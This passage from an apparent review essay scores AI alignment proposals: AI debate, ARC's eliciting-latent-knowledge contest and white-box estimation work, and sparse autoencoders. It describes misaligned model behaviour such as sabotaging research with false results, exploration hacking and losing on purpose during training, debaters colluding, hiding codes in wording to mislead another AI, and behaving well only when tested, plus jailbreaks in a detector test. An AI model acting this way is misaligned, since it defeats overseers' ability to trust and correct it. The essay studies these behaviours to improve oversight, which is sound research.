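Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* and got less favorable results. Debate beat consultancy when the consultant was equally likely to have to defend the right or the wrong answer. It also beat having the judge answer alone when the judge couldn't read the text. On tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate had no consistent advantage over the judge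 working alone.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) likewise read the whole record as showing that debate helps when the debaters have information the judge lacks, but that the benefit hasn't carried over to settings with little or no such gap. That is a serious limitation, because we would expect a superintelligence to be ahead of people mostly in its reasoning. A debater can settle a dispute about a story by quoting the right sentence, but a dispute about a long chain of reasoning may have no such sentence to quote.

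The newest experiments look more closely at the judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), language models write speeches from two sets of instructions. One set fixes the evidence, the order of the sentences and the conclusion, while the other changes only how the speech connects the evidence to the conclusion. If that change alters a judge's verdict, the judge must be reacting to something other than the evidence. The paper concludes, as its title says, that cognitive biases compromise debate. Another paper from the autumn of 2026, written with the Australian AI Safety Institute, carries a similar warning in its title, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026).

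### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020 Beth Barnes, who was running experiments with human debaters alongside Christiano, described the most damaging objection to debate, the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into hard pieces, so that both sides know the argument contains a mistake but neither can find it.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating whether a certain 600-digit number is prime. A computer can quickly show that it is not, without finding any of its factors. Alice lies and says that it is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to find out which, he would have to factor the number, which is far harder than testing whether it is prime. If only one range contains a factor and Bob has to guess, Alice wins nine times out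 of ten. She can make this argument without knowing which claim is false.

When a debater can't locate the flaw in an opponent's argument, lying is easier than refuting the lie, which contradicts the central claim of the 2018 paper "AI Safety via Debate". The prime-counting debate worked only because Bob could always tell which half of the count was wrong. Barnes's debaters found the trick of hiding a flaw this way without anyone planning it, so a model might well find it during training.

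*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents a version of debate in which an honest debater with realistic computing power can always win, even against an opponent with exponentially more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check. An AI that writes code would have to document every part of its program thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. This gives up much of the appeal of debate, which was that the judge needed only one small piece of the argument.

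### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short debates but changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, still breaks the question into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, now only says how likely each claim is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then has to pick one of his estimates and say whether it is too high or too low, and they debate that claim in the same way.

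In the 600-digit example, Bob can say that each of Alice's ten claims is 90 percent likely to be true, which is about right if exactly one is false. Alice can't show that any of these estimates is wrong, because she doesn't know where the factor is. Her argument needs all ten claims to be true, but Bob's estimates imply one false claim on average, so she loses. Under the old rules, she would have won because nobody could find the flaw.

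The paper proves that an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average, using about as much computation as the prover. An honest prover can always win if she can break her argument into parts she can solve and the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts can't overturn the conclusion.

For example, suppose ten claims are all true and Bob cautiously gives each of them 90 percent. On average, he then expects one to be false. If the conclusion needs all ten claims, one false claim is enough to make it fail, although each of his estimates is only ten points too low. If the conclusion needs just six, it fails only when five or more are false, and by his estimates the chance of that is at most one in five. An honest programmer could therefore offer many overlapping tests, so that the case for the code doesn't depend on any one of them.

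The method rejects true conclusions that are supported only by unstable arguments, which makes debate less useful but not less safe. Nobody knows how many important questions this affects, but long arguments in which every step has to hold are an obvious worry.

Another condition, which Irving explained in comments on an online forum, is that one debater (Bob) has to know roughly what the other (Alice) knows. This should hold if they are copies of one model and Bob can see Alice's reasoning or the material she is working from. If Alice is a much stronger model, she may find arguments that Bob can't defend against.

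The first version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability using the wrong kind of probability. Three other researchers found the error, repaired the proof and became coauthors of the version dated July 2026. Mr. L's spreadsheet could not have been corrected this way because nobody else was allowed to look at it.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) is a theoretical study of how much of the judge's time debate would take. But a theorem can't establish whether models in training will stop using obfuscated arguments. Irving has said that the experiments since 2020 were too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem. By Mayo's standard, debate's good results in those experiments are therefore no evidence that the problem has gone away.

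### The safety case sketch

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. The practice comes from industries where accidents can kill people. Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, sketched a safety case for an AI trained by debate. The imagined system is slightly better than people at AI research and works inside an AI company, where the main danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results.

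One copy gives the researchers advice but can't run any code. Another runs experiments in a data center with no outside connection. In 12 hours, it might do what would take people one or two weeks and send back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data center. The researchers don't ask questions that depend on value judgments.

To call this system safe, the company would have to defend four claims:

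1. Training has brought the debaters close to the point where neither could do much better by playing differently.
2. At that point, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps that fraction from growing.
4. The setting is one in which so few errors can't cause a disaster.

The fourth claim limits what the argument could establish. Suppose one answer in a thousand is bad and the system writes 500 reports a year. The company would then get a bad report about once every two years, and might have time to recover from it. But the same error rate would not be reassuring for a system that could seize power with a single action. Buhl and colleagues' main argument doesn't cover such high-stakes settings, though they offer some ideas for them.

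The sketch lists three key assumptions. The first is that the debate method defeats obfuscated arguments, for which the sketch relied on the prover-estimator design. The second is that the judges reward correct answers reliably enough. The third concerns exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies during training so that training can't reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument, in order to keep people from learning about it. Zero-sum rewards don't rule this out, because a model with goals beyond the game may lose on purpose. Yudkowsky has a related fear that the debaters will act as a group and sacrifice themselves for each other.

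One proposed check is to freeze one debater, Alice, and keep training the other, Bob, against her. If Alice's score hardly falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. Buhl and colleagues suggested several such checks but didn't trust any of them, and they said outright that nobody could yet use their sketch to make a strong safety case.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases in general. Engineers in older industries use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, starting with its design, but alignment researchers tend to treat it as a justification to write once the system exists. This criticism only partly applies to the debate sketch, which covers how to train the system and continues into its use. The sketch also makes the debate proposal easier to attack, because a critic can question each assumption on its list.

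### Judges who make the same mistakes

In August 2026 Yudkowsky and Irving, who is now chief scientist of the new research organization Resolution, discussed their disagreements for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky began by saying that aligning a superintelligence was beyond current human institutions, and Irving indicated strong disagreement.

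*Cat-Belling Problems* gives Yudkowsky's account of his argument with Irving about debate. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if human judges made correlated errors, with many of them accepting the same bad steps. Debate clearly wouldn't work if every judge flipped a coin, so he asked what property judges need that coin flips lack, other than errors that cancel out when there are enough judges. Irving said it was a good question and that he might need to get back to him. Several people at the conference later said this exchange had changed their minds.

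Correlation between judges' mistakes can greatly affect how often the majority is right. Suppose 101 judges are each right 60 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right 60 percent of the time, the same as a single judge.

Real judges are probably somewhere in between. Suppose each judge is right 70 percent of the time on four fifths of the questions, but only 20 percent of the time on the rest, where a widespread misconception misleads people. Each judge is still right 60 percent of the time overall. A large panel will be right on nearly all of the first group and wrong on nearly all of the second, so adding more judges can't raise its accuracy above about 80 percent.

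AI judges can also share mistakes. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to AI judges whose verdicts are highly correlated, so that a panel reflects a real diversity of views. This prevents false confidence, but if all 101 judges share a mistake, the reweighted panel amounts to a single judge who is still wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) points out that shared weights and training data may make AI outputs more correlated than people's, so the problem could be worse for AI judges.

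Debaters can also look for mistakes that the judges share and exploit them, as the liars did with the 8s and 9s. Suppose an honest argument has 100 steps, and the judges consistently misjudge 1 percent of such steps, scattered at random. The chance that they judge all 100 correctly is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. In the other 63 percent of cases, a dishonest opponent who knows the judges well can steer the debate to a step that they will wrongly reject. Asking the judges several times and taking the majority answer would help with random slips, but not with a misconception they all share.

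Hilton and Irving called systematic human error a weak point of debate and described a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (May 2025). In his forum comments, Irving suggests imagining that people checked every branch of an argument instead of only the one the debaters choose. If systematic bias would make even that slow process unsafe, then a faster version of it can't be trusted either. He calls systematic bias "a big issue" and gives the example of safety research, where people love to be optimistic that a new scheme might work. Some methods may tolerate certain kinds of systematic error, but he doesn't say they tolerate every kind.

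One possible answer to Yudkowsky is that judges can be biased on many questions as long as they are reliable on small enough ones. For this to work, every false argument must contain a weak point that the honest side can find and reduce to a question most people get right, and no true argument can contain a step most people get wrong. Coin flips lack this property, but judges could have it even if they were badly biased about the original question. For example, people who misjudge whether a program is safe may still agree on which version of a library it uses. Yudkowsky, however, doubts that a question can always be asked in a way that leads most judges to the right answer. The property looks most plausible for code and mathematics, and least plausible for questions such as whether an alignment plan will work on a superintelligence.

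Supporters of debate can also reply that fallible judges are a problem for every approach. The raters who score chatbot answers make shared mistakes, the owner of an assistance robot may approve the wrong action, and CEV's Last Judge might reject a good future. This is a fair reply to anyone who prefers one of those methods to debate, which at least gives one of the AIs a reason to point out the other's errors. But it doesn't show that debate works, because a plan with an unsolved step can't be relied on until someone solves it, even if other plans share that step.

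An experiment could test this disagreement directly. Researchers would collect questions with known answers that most people get confidently wrong, and have trained debaters argue about them in front of large panels. Supporters of debate would predict beforehand how far the majority would move toward the truth as the debates grew longer. Panels of people with different backgrounds would show how much of the error is shared. If skilled debaters pushed the majority further from the truth, or if accuracy stopped improving well below a level anyone would rely on, the results would support Yudkowsky's objection, which now rests on arithmetic.

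### Scores

| Question | First paper, 2018 | With later work, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism specificity | 1 | 2 |
| Key step | 1 | 1 |
| Testable predictions | 2 | 2 |
| Adversarial evaluation | 0 | 1 |
| Transfer argument | 1 | 1 |

In 2018, an outside researcher could have reproduced the image game, but would have had to guess how to choose and instruct human judges for any more realistic test. Other teams have since run debates with both people and language models, and the prover-estimator paper defines its rules mathematically.

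The key step stays at 1 because the prover-estimator design addresses one reason for thinking lies will win, but nobody has addressed the one about shared mistakes. Christiano, one of the three people behind the original proposal, doesn't seem to think debate is enough by itself. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he gave no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

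Debate is the first of these cases to earn a 2 for testable predictions. "AI Safety via Debate" predicted that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, which is the claim skeptics doubt, and Barnes found arguments for which it was false. Debate's proponents accepted the result and changed the design. The new design also makes the risky prediction that obfuscated arguments will become a losing strategy, which an experiment with enough statistical power could test.

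Attacks on debate have been unusually productive, but many came from people who worked on debate, and nobody has yet run a full contest with rules fixed beforehand. A strict judge might therefore still give debate a score of 0.

Debate's score for the transfer argument stays at 1 rather than 2. The argument in the 2018 paper depends on people being good enough judges for honesty to win. Khan and colleagues found, using models of different strengths, that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts. But those debaters were ahead of the judges because they had read the story. Researchers haven't shown that accuracy keeps rising when the debaters are ahead in reasoning.

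## The contest on eliciting latent knowledge

Debate only works if the judge eventually reaches a question that people can answer. Christiano, one of its inventors, came to think that even a perfect version would leave a problem unsolved, because a model may learn things that people couldn't work out in time with all the AI help available to them. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), a report written at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report what it knows in such cases, rather than what a person would believe. The problem is also called ELK. ARC then offered prizes for good answers in a contest open to anyone, and judged 197 proposals by one published rule.

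### The diamond and the camera

ARC's example is a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system controls the vault's devices, and the owners watch through a camera. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the camera would show if a given plan were carried out. Another part searches for plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Many of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the video.

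A plan might look good on video because it stops the robber, or because the robber tapes a photo of the diamond over the lens, an example from Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022). In the second case, the predictor must still somehow represent the tampering, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show afterward. More cameras would help for a while, but ARC didn't want to depend on staying ahead of a system that was searching for ways to fool the cameras.

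The developers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure what happened, and hope that it will also be honest in harder cases. Two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training:

- The direct translator finds what the predictor knows about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
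- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and says that.

With the photo over the lens, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. Nothing in the training data favors the direct translator. If the labelers make even one mistake, the human simulator does slightly better on the training data, because it copies the mistake.

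### Builder and breaker

ARC looked for a solution by playing a game on paper between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a possible world in which the strategy would produce a bad reporter, including how the predictor and people reason in that world. The builder can argue that this world is inconsistent or that the strategy would work there. If neither argument succeeds, the builder needs a new strategy.

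A bad answer counts against a proposal only if it is unambiguous, meaning that the model understands the question, its answer is plainly wrong, and it knows better. A reporter meets all three conditions if it says the diamond is in the room when the predictor has predicted that a robber will swap it for a fake. This standard let ARC avoid arguing about what "knowledge" means in borderline cases.

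In one round, the builder has a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the results. A reporter that imitates the watchers will be wrong whenever the trick works. The breaker answers that the reporter could instead imitate a more careful watcher, who checks for every trick a person might think of. That reporter would do perfectly in training but would miss a trick based on some fact about transistors that no person knows.

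The builder might instead penalize the reporter for using a lot of computation, since looking up an answer should take less work than simulating a person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that simulating a person always takes 1,000 units of computation, while direct translation takes one unit for every ten parts of the predictor. If the predictor has 5,000 parts, translation takes 500 units and the penalty favors it. But if the predictor has 50,000 parts, translation takes 5,000 units and the penalty favors the human simulator. Christiano and his coauthors thought this counterexample was weaker than the earlier ones, because somebody might find questions that are hard for a simulator but easy for a translator.

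The breaker doesn't have to show that such a world is likely. ARC set this strict standard mainly because a method suited to human-level AI might fail soon afterward, with little warning and no time to find another. Christiano and colleagues also said that by working on paper they could reject many strategies in the time it would take to test one.

### The rules and the results

*Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a strategy that survived the counterexamples already on ARC's list. The strategy didn't have to solve the problem. ARC could still break it, as long as doing so required a new assumption about the world. The assumptions already on the list included predictors of any size, people whose thinking is easy to imitate, and tampering that leaves no trace. Entrants could also argue that some of these assumptions contradicted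 each other. If ARC posted a new counterexample during the contest, later entries had to answer that one too.

The rule for vague ideas was the best part of the design. Entrants had to either describe an idea precisely enough for ARC to implement it "without wondering if that's really what you meant", or submit a broad idea with their own counterexample defeating the whole category. This stops authors from switching to another version each time someone breaks one. It also rewards people for attacking their own ideas, as Schneier wanted amateur cryptographers to do. ARC offered to comment on rough outlines by email and encouraged "dumb questions", which made the rules easier for outsiders to learn.

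The Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded $70,000, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. The largest award was $20,000, to Sam Marks. The other winners included an anonymous entrant and Jacob Hilton, who is now ARC's vice president of research. Holden Karnofsky's entries would have earned $15,000, but he was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board.

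By the end, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. About one proposal in six won a prize, and none won the full $50,000. ARC's *ELK prize results* sorted about 90 percent of the entries into families and explained why each family failed. Some entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered.

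### Three ideas and what broke them

**Rewarding answers that vary.** Suppose 100 situations produce the same reassuring video, but the diamond is missing in ten of them. The human simulator outputs "safe" all 100 times, while the direct translator outputs "gone" in those ten. Some entrants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes.

A reporter can earn this reward without being honest. Suppose that in each of 100 cases, a person watching the video would think there was a 10 percent chance that the diamond was gone, and that it is gone in ten of them. The reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick about ten cases at random and answer "gone" in those. Its answers vary as much as the direct translator's, but on average it correctly reports only one of the ten thefts. ARC had already listed this counterexample,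 so the best entries of this kind received only honorable mentions.

Several entrants proposed penalizing a reporter whose answers change a lot when the world has changed only a little. For example, a robber might put up a screen showing a film of the diamond, taking one second to put it up in the first theft, half a second in the next, and then a quarter. In the tenth theft, the screen goes up between two frames of the video, so the camera misses it. This theft is almost identical to the ninth, so the direct translator gives almost the same answers, but the human simulator switches to "safe" after answering "gone" for the first nine.

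The difficulty is measuring how much the world has changed. The obvious method, comparing the predictor's internal states, can fail if the predictor stores its knowledge as something like sentences, because inserting the word "not" barely changes the state but reverses its meaning. The direct translator then makes sudden changes too, and the penalty may favor the simulator. ARC tried to find a better definition of a small change but couldn't.

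Entrants proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers help a second AI with a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Honest answers should help because they contain information about what really happened.

The reporter could cheat by hiding a code in its wording. "The diamond is safe" and "the diamond remains safe" mean the same to a person but could convey different information to the second AI. ARC thought this was almost always possible, so it gave only honorable mentions to entries that such a code would defeat. Some entrants blocked the code by allowing only short, fixed answers and checking them for consistency. To defeat this approach, ARC had to imagine the reporter encoding messages in facts nobody could check, such as events on the far side of the moon. It considered this a substantial new assumption and gave these entries prizes.

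The rule worked as intended here. Both versions failed, but the breaker had to make more assumptions to defeat the second, and ARC could specify the extra assumptions exactly. A reader can learn more from this result than from the usual verdict that a plan is "promising".

### How far to trust ARC's verdicts

A counterexample in this contest might describe something that never happens. Some entrants proposed detecting human simulators by checking whether a reporter contained machinery for predicting people. ARC answered that the reporter might scramble this machinery so thoroughly that no efficient program could recognize it. One entrant objected that the known methods for such scrambling were far too slow. One published estimate for a circuit that multiplies two-bit numbers was 10²⁷ years. ARC replied that the slowdown was a fixed factor, and that the breaker could assume as large a gap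 between simulating and translating as they liked. The entrant conceded that this was enough under the rules, but still expected the detector to work in practice.

Both could be right, because ARC's standard was so strict that a proposal would have been impressive if it survived, but its failure was weak evidence against using it on the next generation of models. Another reader complained that the standard excluded the best directions. Many different models can fit the same data, so this reader thought any solution has to rely on some known structure in the model, and no such solution can work for every possible model. ARC was betting that a general solution existed, but the contest couldn't settle whether one did.

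ARC also decided what counted as a new counterexample. Under the rules, it awarded prizes at its own discretion, and it later admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. Any contest of this kind needs some judgment, since a proposal can fail for a reason that shares the structure of a listed counterexample but isn't identical to it. But ARC didn't plan to correct mistakes, and entrants couldn't appeal. It also didn't publish all the entries, so outsiders can't check how consistently it applied the rule.

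Readers can check one case, because the entrant disputed ARC's verdict in public. The entrant said that no known counterexample defeated their fifth proposal and that ARC had put it in the wrong family. An ARC researcher first defended the verdict, then admitted to having misremembered the proposal, and later turned out to have been discussing a different one by the same entrant. After several more exchanges, the researcher suggested a new counterexample but said it was "not yet a formal description". The discussion is to ARC's credit, and it narrowed the disagreement. It also shows that a written rule doesn't prevent errors when a few people have to read 197 proposals in a couple of months. The entrant's description was also open to misreading, since ARC had to ask how the proposal represented probabilities before it could say what would defeat the proposal.

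ARC's forecasts about its own research were harder to check than the entries. In its 2021 report, ARC expected to have made significant progress by the end of 2022 toward either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem was hard, but it didn't define significant progress. Christiano gave even odds that a worst-case solution was possible. In ARC's discussion with readers after the contest, Mark Xu put the chance of solving the entire problem at about one in three. He said that ARC would keep going until a counterexample showed that its basic intuitions were wrong, or until it had worked for a long time without tangible progress. The first condition is definite, but the second can't be checked without specifying a length of time.

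### Testing on real models

Contestants could enter and win without running an experiment. This made it easy for outsiders to take part, but it also meant that a winning entry might have been hard to train or might have made the predictor much worse. A visitor's account, *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), says that ELK made sense philosophically but was difficult to turn into experiments on current models. EleutherAI, a research group that took up the problem, notes in its *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that the most common way to investigate what a model knows is to ask it in some way. The two reporters are hardest to tell apart by this method.

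Researchers can partly test the contest's penalties by creating a small gap between what a model knows and what people can see. They could train a predictor on recordings from a simulated vault, where the simulation's records show whether the diamond is there. Using only obvious thefts, they would train some reporters in the ordinary way and others with one of the penalties, then ask them all about thefts that the video hides. Each penalty's author would predict beforehand how many hidden thefts their reporter would catch. If a penalty made no difference even here, few people would expect it to help with a superintelligence. Success would be weaker evidence, because researchers can hide only the kinds of tampering that they understand. ARC similarly objected that honesty learned by training reporters in simulation might not carry over to the real world.

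### ARC's bet in 2026

ARC still wants to use a model's internals to find out what it is doing, but has turned to a narrower problem. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) starts with a program that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or harmless. Developers would like to know how often the model produces a catastrophic output, and to train it until that rate is close to zero. Sampling, the obvious method, means running the model many times and counting, which is hopeless if catastrophic outputs are very rare.

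Suppose a catastrophe requires three things to go wrong at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If they are independent, the probability of all three is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Finding this by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew that the three were independent could estimate each one separately, with about three million runs in all. But if the second and third always follow the first, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than if they were independent. A misaligned model might contain such a connection, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the method accounts for the way the parts work together.

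ARC wants a computer to have this understanding, since an explanation of a large model might be as long as the model itself and no easier for people to read. ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it is made without assuming that unseen behavior resembles behavior already seen. A mechanistic estimator would not rate a model as safe on the grounds that it had passed 100 tests. The aim is to deal with models that behave well only when tested.

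The central conjecture is the matching sampling principle. The version in *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is roughly that some mechanistic method, given suitable advice about a model's structure, is at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. ARC has methods that beat sampling on wide networks with random weights, but they break down as the networks get deeper. Trained networks are harder still. Nobody has fully explained the *AlgZoo* collection of models, which have fewer than 1,500 parameters each, whereas leading language models have many billions.

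In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) started a second contest, scored by measurement. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes for programs that estimate the average output of random networks. The program with the smallest error within a fixed computing budget wins, whatever method it uses. ARC said beforehand that it strongly expected the best possible programs to be mechanistic, so a sampling program that kept winning would be evidence against that expectation. ARC now describes its earlier prizes as either more educational or less central to its research.

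Measurement removes most judgment calls but creates other problems. Contestants could cheat by tampering with the tool that counts computation, which ARC warned them about. They also have a reason to keep good methods secret. *A technique census of Phase 1* mentions a participant who found that 864 of 1,405 graded submissions had scored better than the participant's own, nearly all without a published explanation. ARC also planned a separate prize for its favorite written contribution, which requires some judgment. The second phase, which closed on October 17, used networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

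A network with random weights has no aims and nothing to hide, so success in this contest would be only a first step. Michael Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), lists the missing steps in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. ARC would have to find structure in trained networks, deal with real-world data, and decide what behavior to reward. Winer says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure in a trained network. The part closest to the original problem is a tool for detecting when an output looks good for the wrong reasons, as when the video shows a diamond only because a photo of one is in front of the camera. Nobody has turned the idea for this tool into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly put it aside.

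A counterexample from 2022 still influences ARC's work. It raised the possibility that a finished model could be scrambled beyond recognition, in which case studying it after training might be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to watch the model during training and record each piece of structure as it appears. The counterexample gave ARC a reason to try this even if real models never scramble themselves.

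The new programme could become unfalsifiable, because ARC believes that every surprising regularity in a computation has an explanation. When an estimate is wrong, ARC can always say that there is structure it hasn't found yet, as astronomers did rightly with Neptune and wrongly with Vulcan. The bet is testable because it limits how hard explanations can be to find. Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that explaining a behavior should not be much harder than finding it by training, though he thinks this is less likely than not to hold. If explanations of even small trained networks remain much harder to find than the networks were to train, ARC can't save the claim by searching for longer.

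Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary. He describes the programme as a backup in case existing methods fail, which he considers 20 to 30 percent likely before AI is broadly superhuman. He also calls it "a specific and falsifiable technical bet" and says that, if it fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. This commitment is much better than the one from 2021, but it would be better still if ARC named the results that would make it stop.

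ARC has been fairly receptive to criticism. Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, recommended three critical posts by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher. One objection in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* is that an explanation of limited size might leave out a model's scheming, because the scheming contributes nothing to the training performance being explained. Someone who had recently returned to ARC replied that its answers to most such questions were clearer in 2026, and at least "much bolder".

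### Scores

| Question | Typical contest entry, 2022 | ARC's programme, 2021 | ARC's programme, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism specificity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Key step | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Testable predictions | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Adversarial evaluation | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Transfer argument | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The key step is to make training produce the direct translator rather than the human simulator. Unlike many famous proposals, the typical entry addressed its key step directly, but a known counterexample defeated its answer. It described a procedure, but ARC often had to guess at missing details. An experiment could have produced evidence against it, but few people would have been surprised if it had worked in easy cases.

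The contest came closer to full marks for adversarial evaluation than any earlier case. People other than the author tried to break each entry, using a public list. On a strict reading, the contest still scores only 1, because the judges had wide discretion and most entries were never published.

ARC's 2021 report described several strategies in detail, but none worked, and it made no prediction that an observation could clearly refute. The 2026 programme earns a 2 for predictions because ARC has said which kind of method should win and the whole plan depends on that claim. ARC's score for specificity stays at 1 because an outsider could run its estimators on random networks but couldn't build the rest of the plan. Matolcsi's criticism raises the score for adversarial evaluation to 1, but nobody has yet attacked the whole programme under agreed rules.

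The transfer scores are for naming a condition that must hold as models grow. In 2022, the condition was that direct translation had to take less computation than simulating a person, even for larger predictors. Now it is that the computation needed to explain a network must grow no faster than the computation needed to train it. Researchers could test this second condition on trained networks of increasing size, starting with the tiny ones that ARC can't yet explain.

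## Sparse autoencoders for reading what a model represents

In ARC's contest, a reporter trained on human labels could learn to say what people would believe. Some researchers hoped to avoid this by reading a model's internal state directly. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* (2023) explains that people know exactly what arithmetic each neuron in a model does, but not why the arithmetic leads to the model's behavior, which makes it hard to diagnose failures or certify that a model is safe. If researchers could break the internal state into parts people understand, overseers could look for dangerous aims, such as an intention to deceive the user, before the model acted on them.

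The most ambitious version of this plan, sometimes called "enumerative safety", is to list everything a model represents and check that nothing on the list is dangerous. The list would have to be complete, because if it left out the model's one dangerous aim, it would only make people overconfident.

The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, has been the main tool for making such a list. Its supporters made a falsifiable prediction about current models. The prediction partly failed, and some of them changed their plans as a result.

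### Superposition

Researchers have repeatedly found individual neurons that respond to unrelated things, which makes it hard to list a model's concepts by examining one neuron at a time. A famous example, from an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using combinations of neurons. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* (2026), neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean cat, 1 and 3 chair, and 2 and 3 bread, so each neuron helps represent two unrelated things. With 100 neurons, there are 4,950 such pairs. This works only if few concepts are present at once, because a cat on a chair and a cat eating bread both make all three neurons fire and can't be told apart.

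### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a separate, smaller network that rewrites a model's internal state as a sum of a few features from a long list. If x is the list of numbers that make up the internal state at some point in the model, the SAE looks for

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

Each d is a feature's direction, the pattern of numbers that represents the feature. Each z is how strongly that feature is present, and it is zero for most features. In a typical case from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), the internal state has 2,304 numbers and the SAE has 73,728 features.

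Training adjusts the SAE to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over a large amount of text:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ).

The first term is the squared difference between the real state, x, and the SAE's reconstruction of it, x̂. The second is a charge for using features, and λ sets how high the charge is. (Some newer designs limit the number of active features instead.)

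Suppose a model has two neurons and three concepts, with the directions cat = (1, 0), bread = (0, 1) and chair = (0.6, 0.8). The internal state is (3, 4). Two explanations reproduce it exactly:

- cat at strength 3 and bread at strength 4, for a total strength of 7
- chair at strength 5, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)

If λ is 0.1, the first explanation has a loss of 0.7 and the second 0.5, so training favors the chair. This is usually sensible, because one concept is a simpler explanation than two that happen to occur in the right proportion. But if the text was about a cat and some bread, the SAE's explanation is wrong even though its reconstruction is perfect.

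Researchers don't specify which concepts the SAE should learn. After training, people or another AI system read the texts that activate each feature most strongly and label the feature. They can also turn a feature up, which is called steering, and see whether the model starts writing about that concept.

### What the programme predicted

The early results included attractive examples, such as a feature for God in a model with only 512 neurons, but such examples are weak evidence. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because the standard analysis made false positives likely. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that SAEs and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights,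 which haven't learned anything.

A riskier prediction is that features will outperform simpler methods at useful tasks. The obvious comparison is with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal state, fitted to labeled examples of whatever people want to detect. Probes take little compute to train, but someone has to know what to look for and supply the labels.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that had put a lot of work into SAEs, reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with ambitious safety goals, they should make something new possible today. In March 2025 the team published the results of a test on detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. Some harmful requests came with a jailbreak, text meant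 to trick the model into complying. Some harmless ones quoted a harmful request but only asked how many words it contained. The test set used different tricks from the training set, such as asking the model to repeat the request in capitals.

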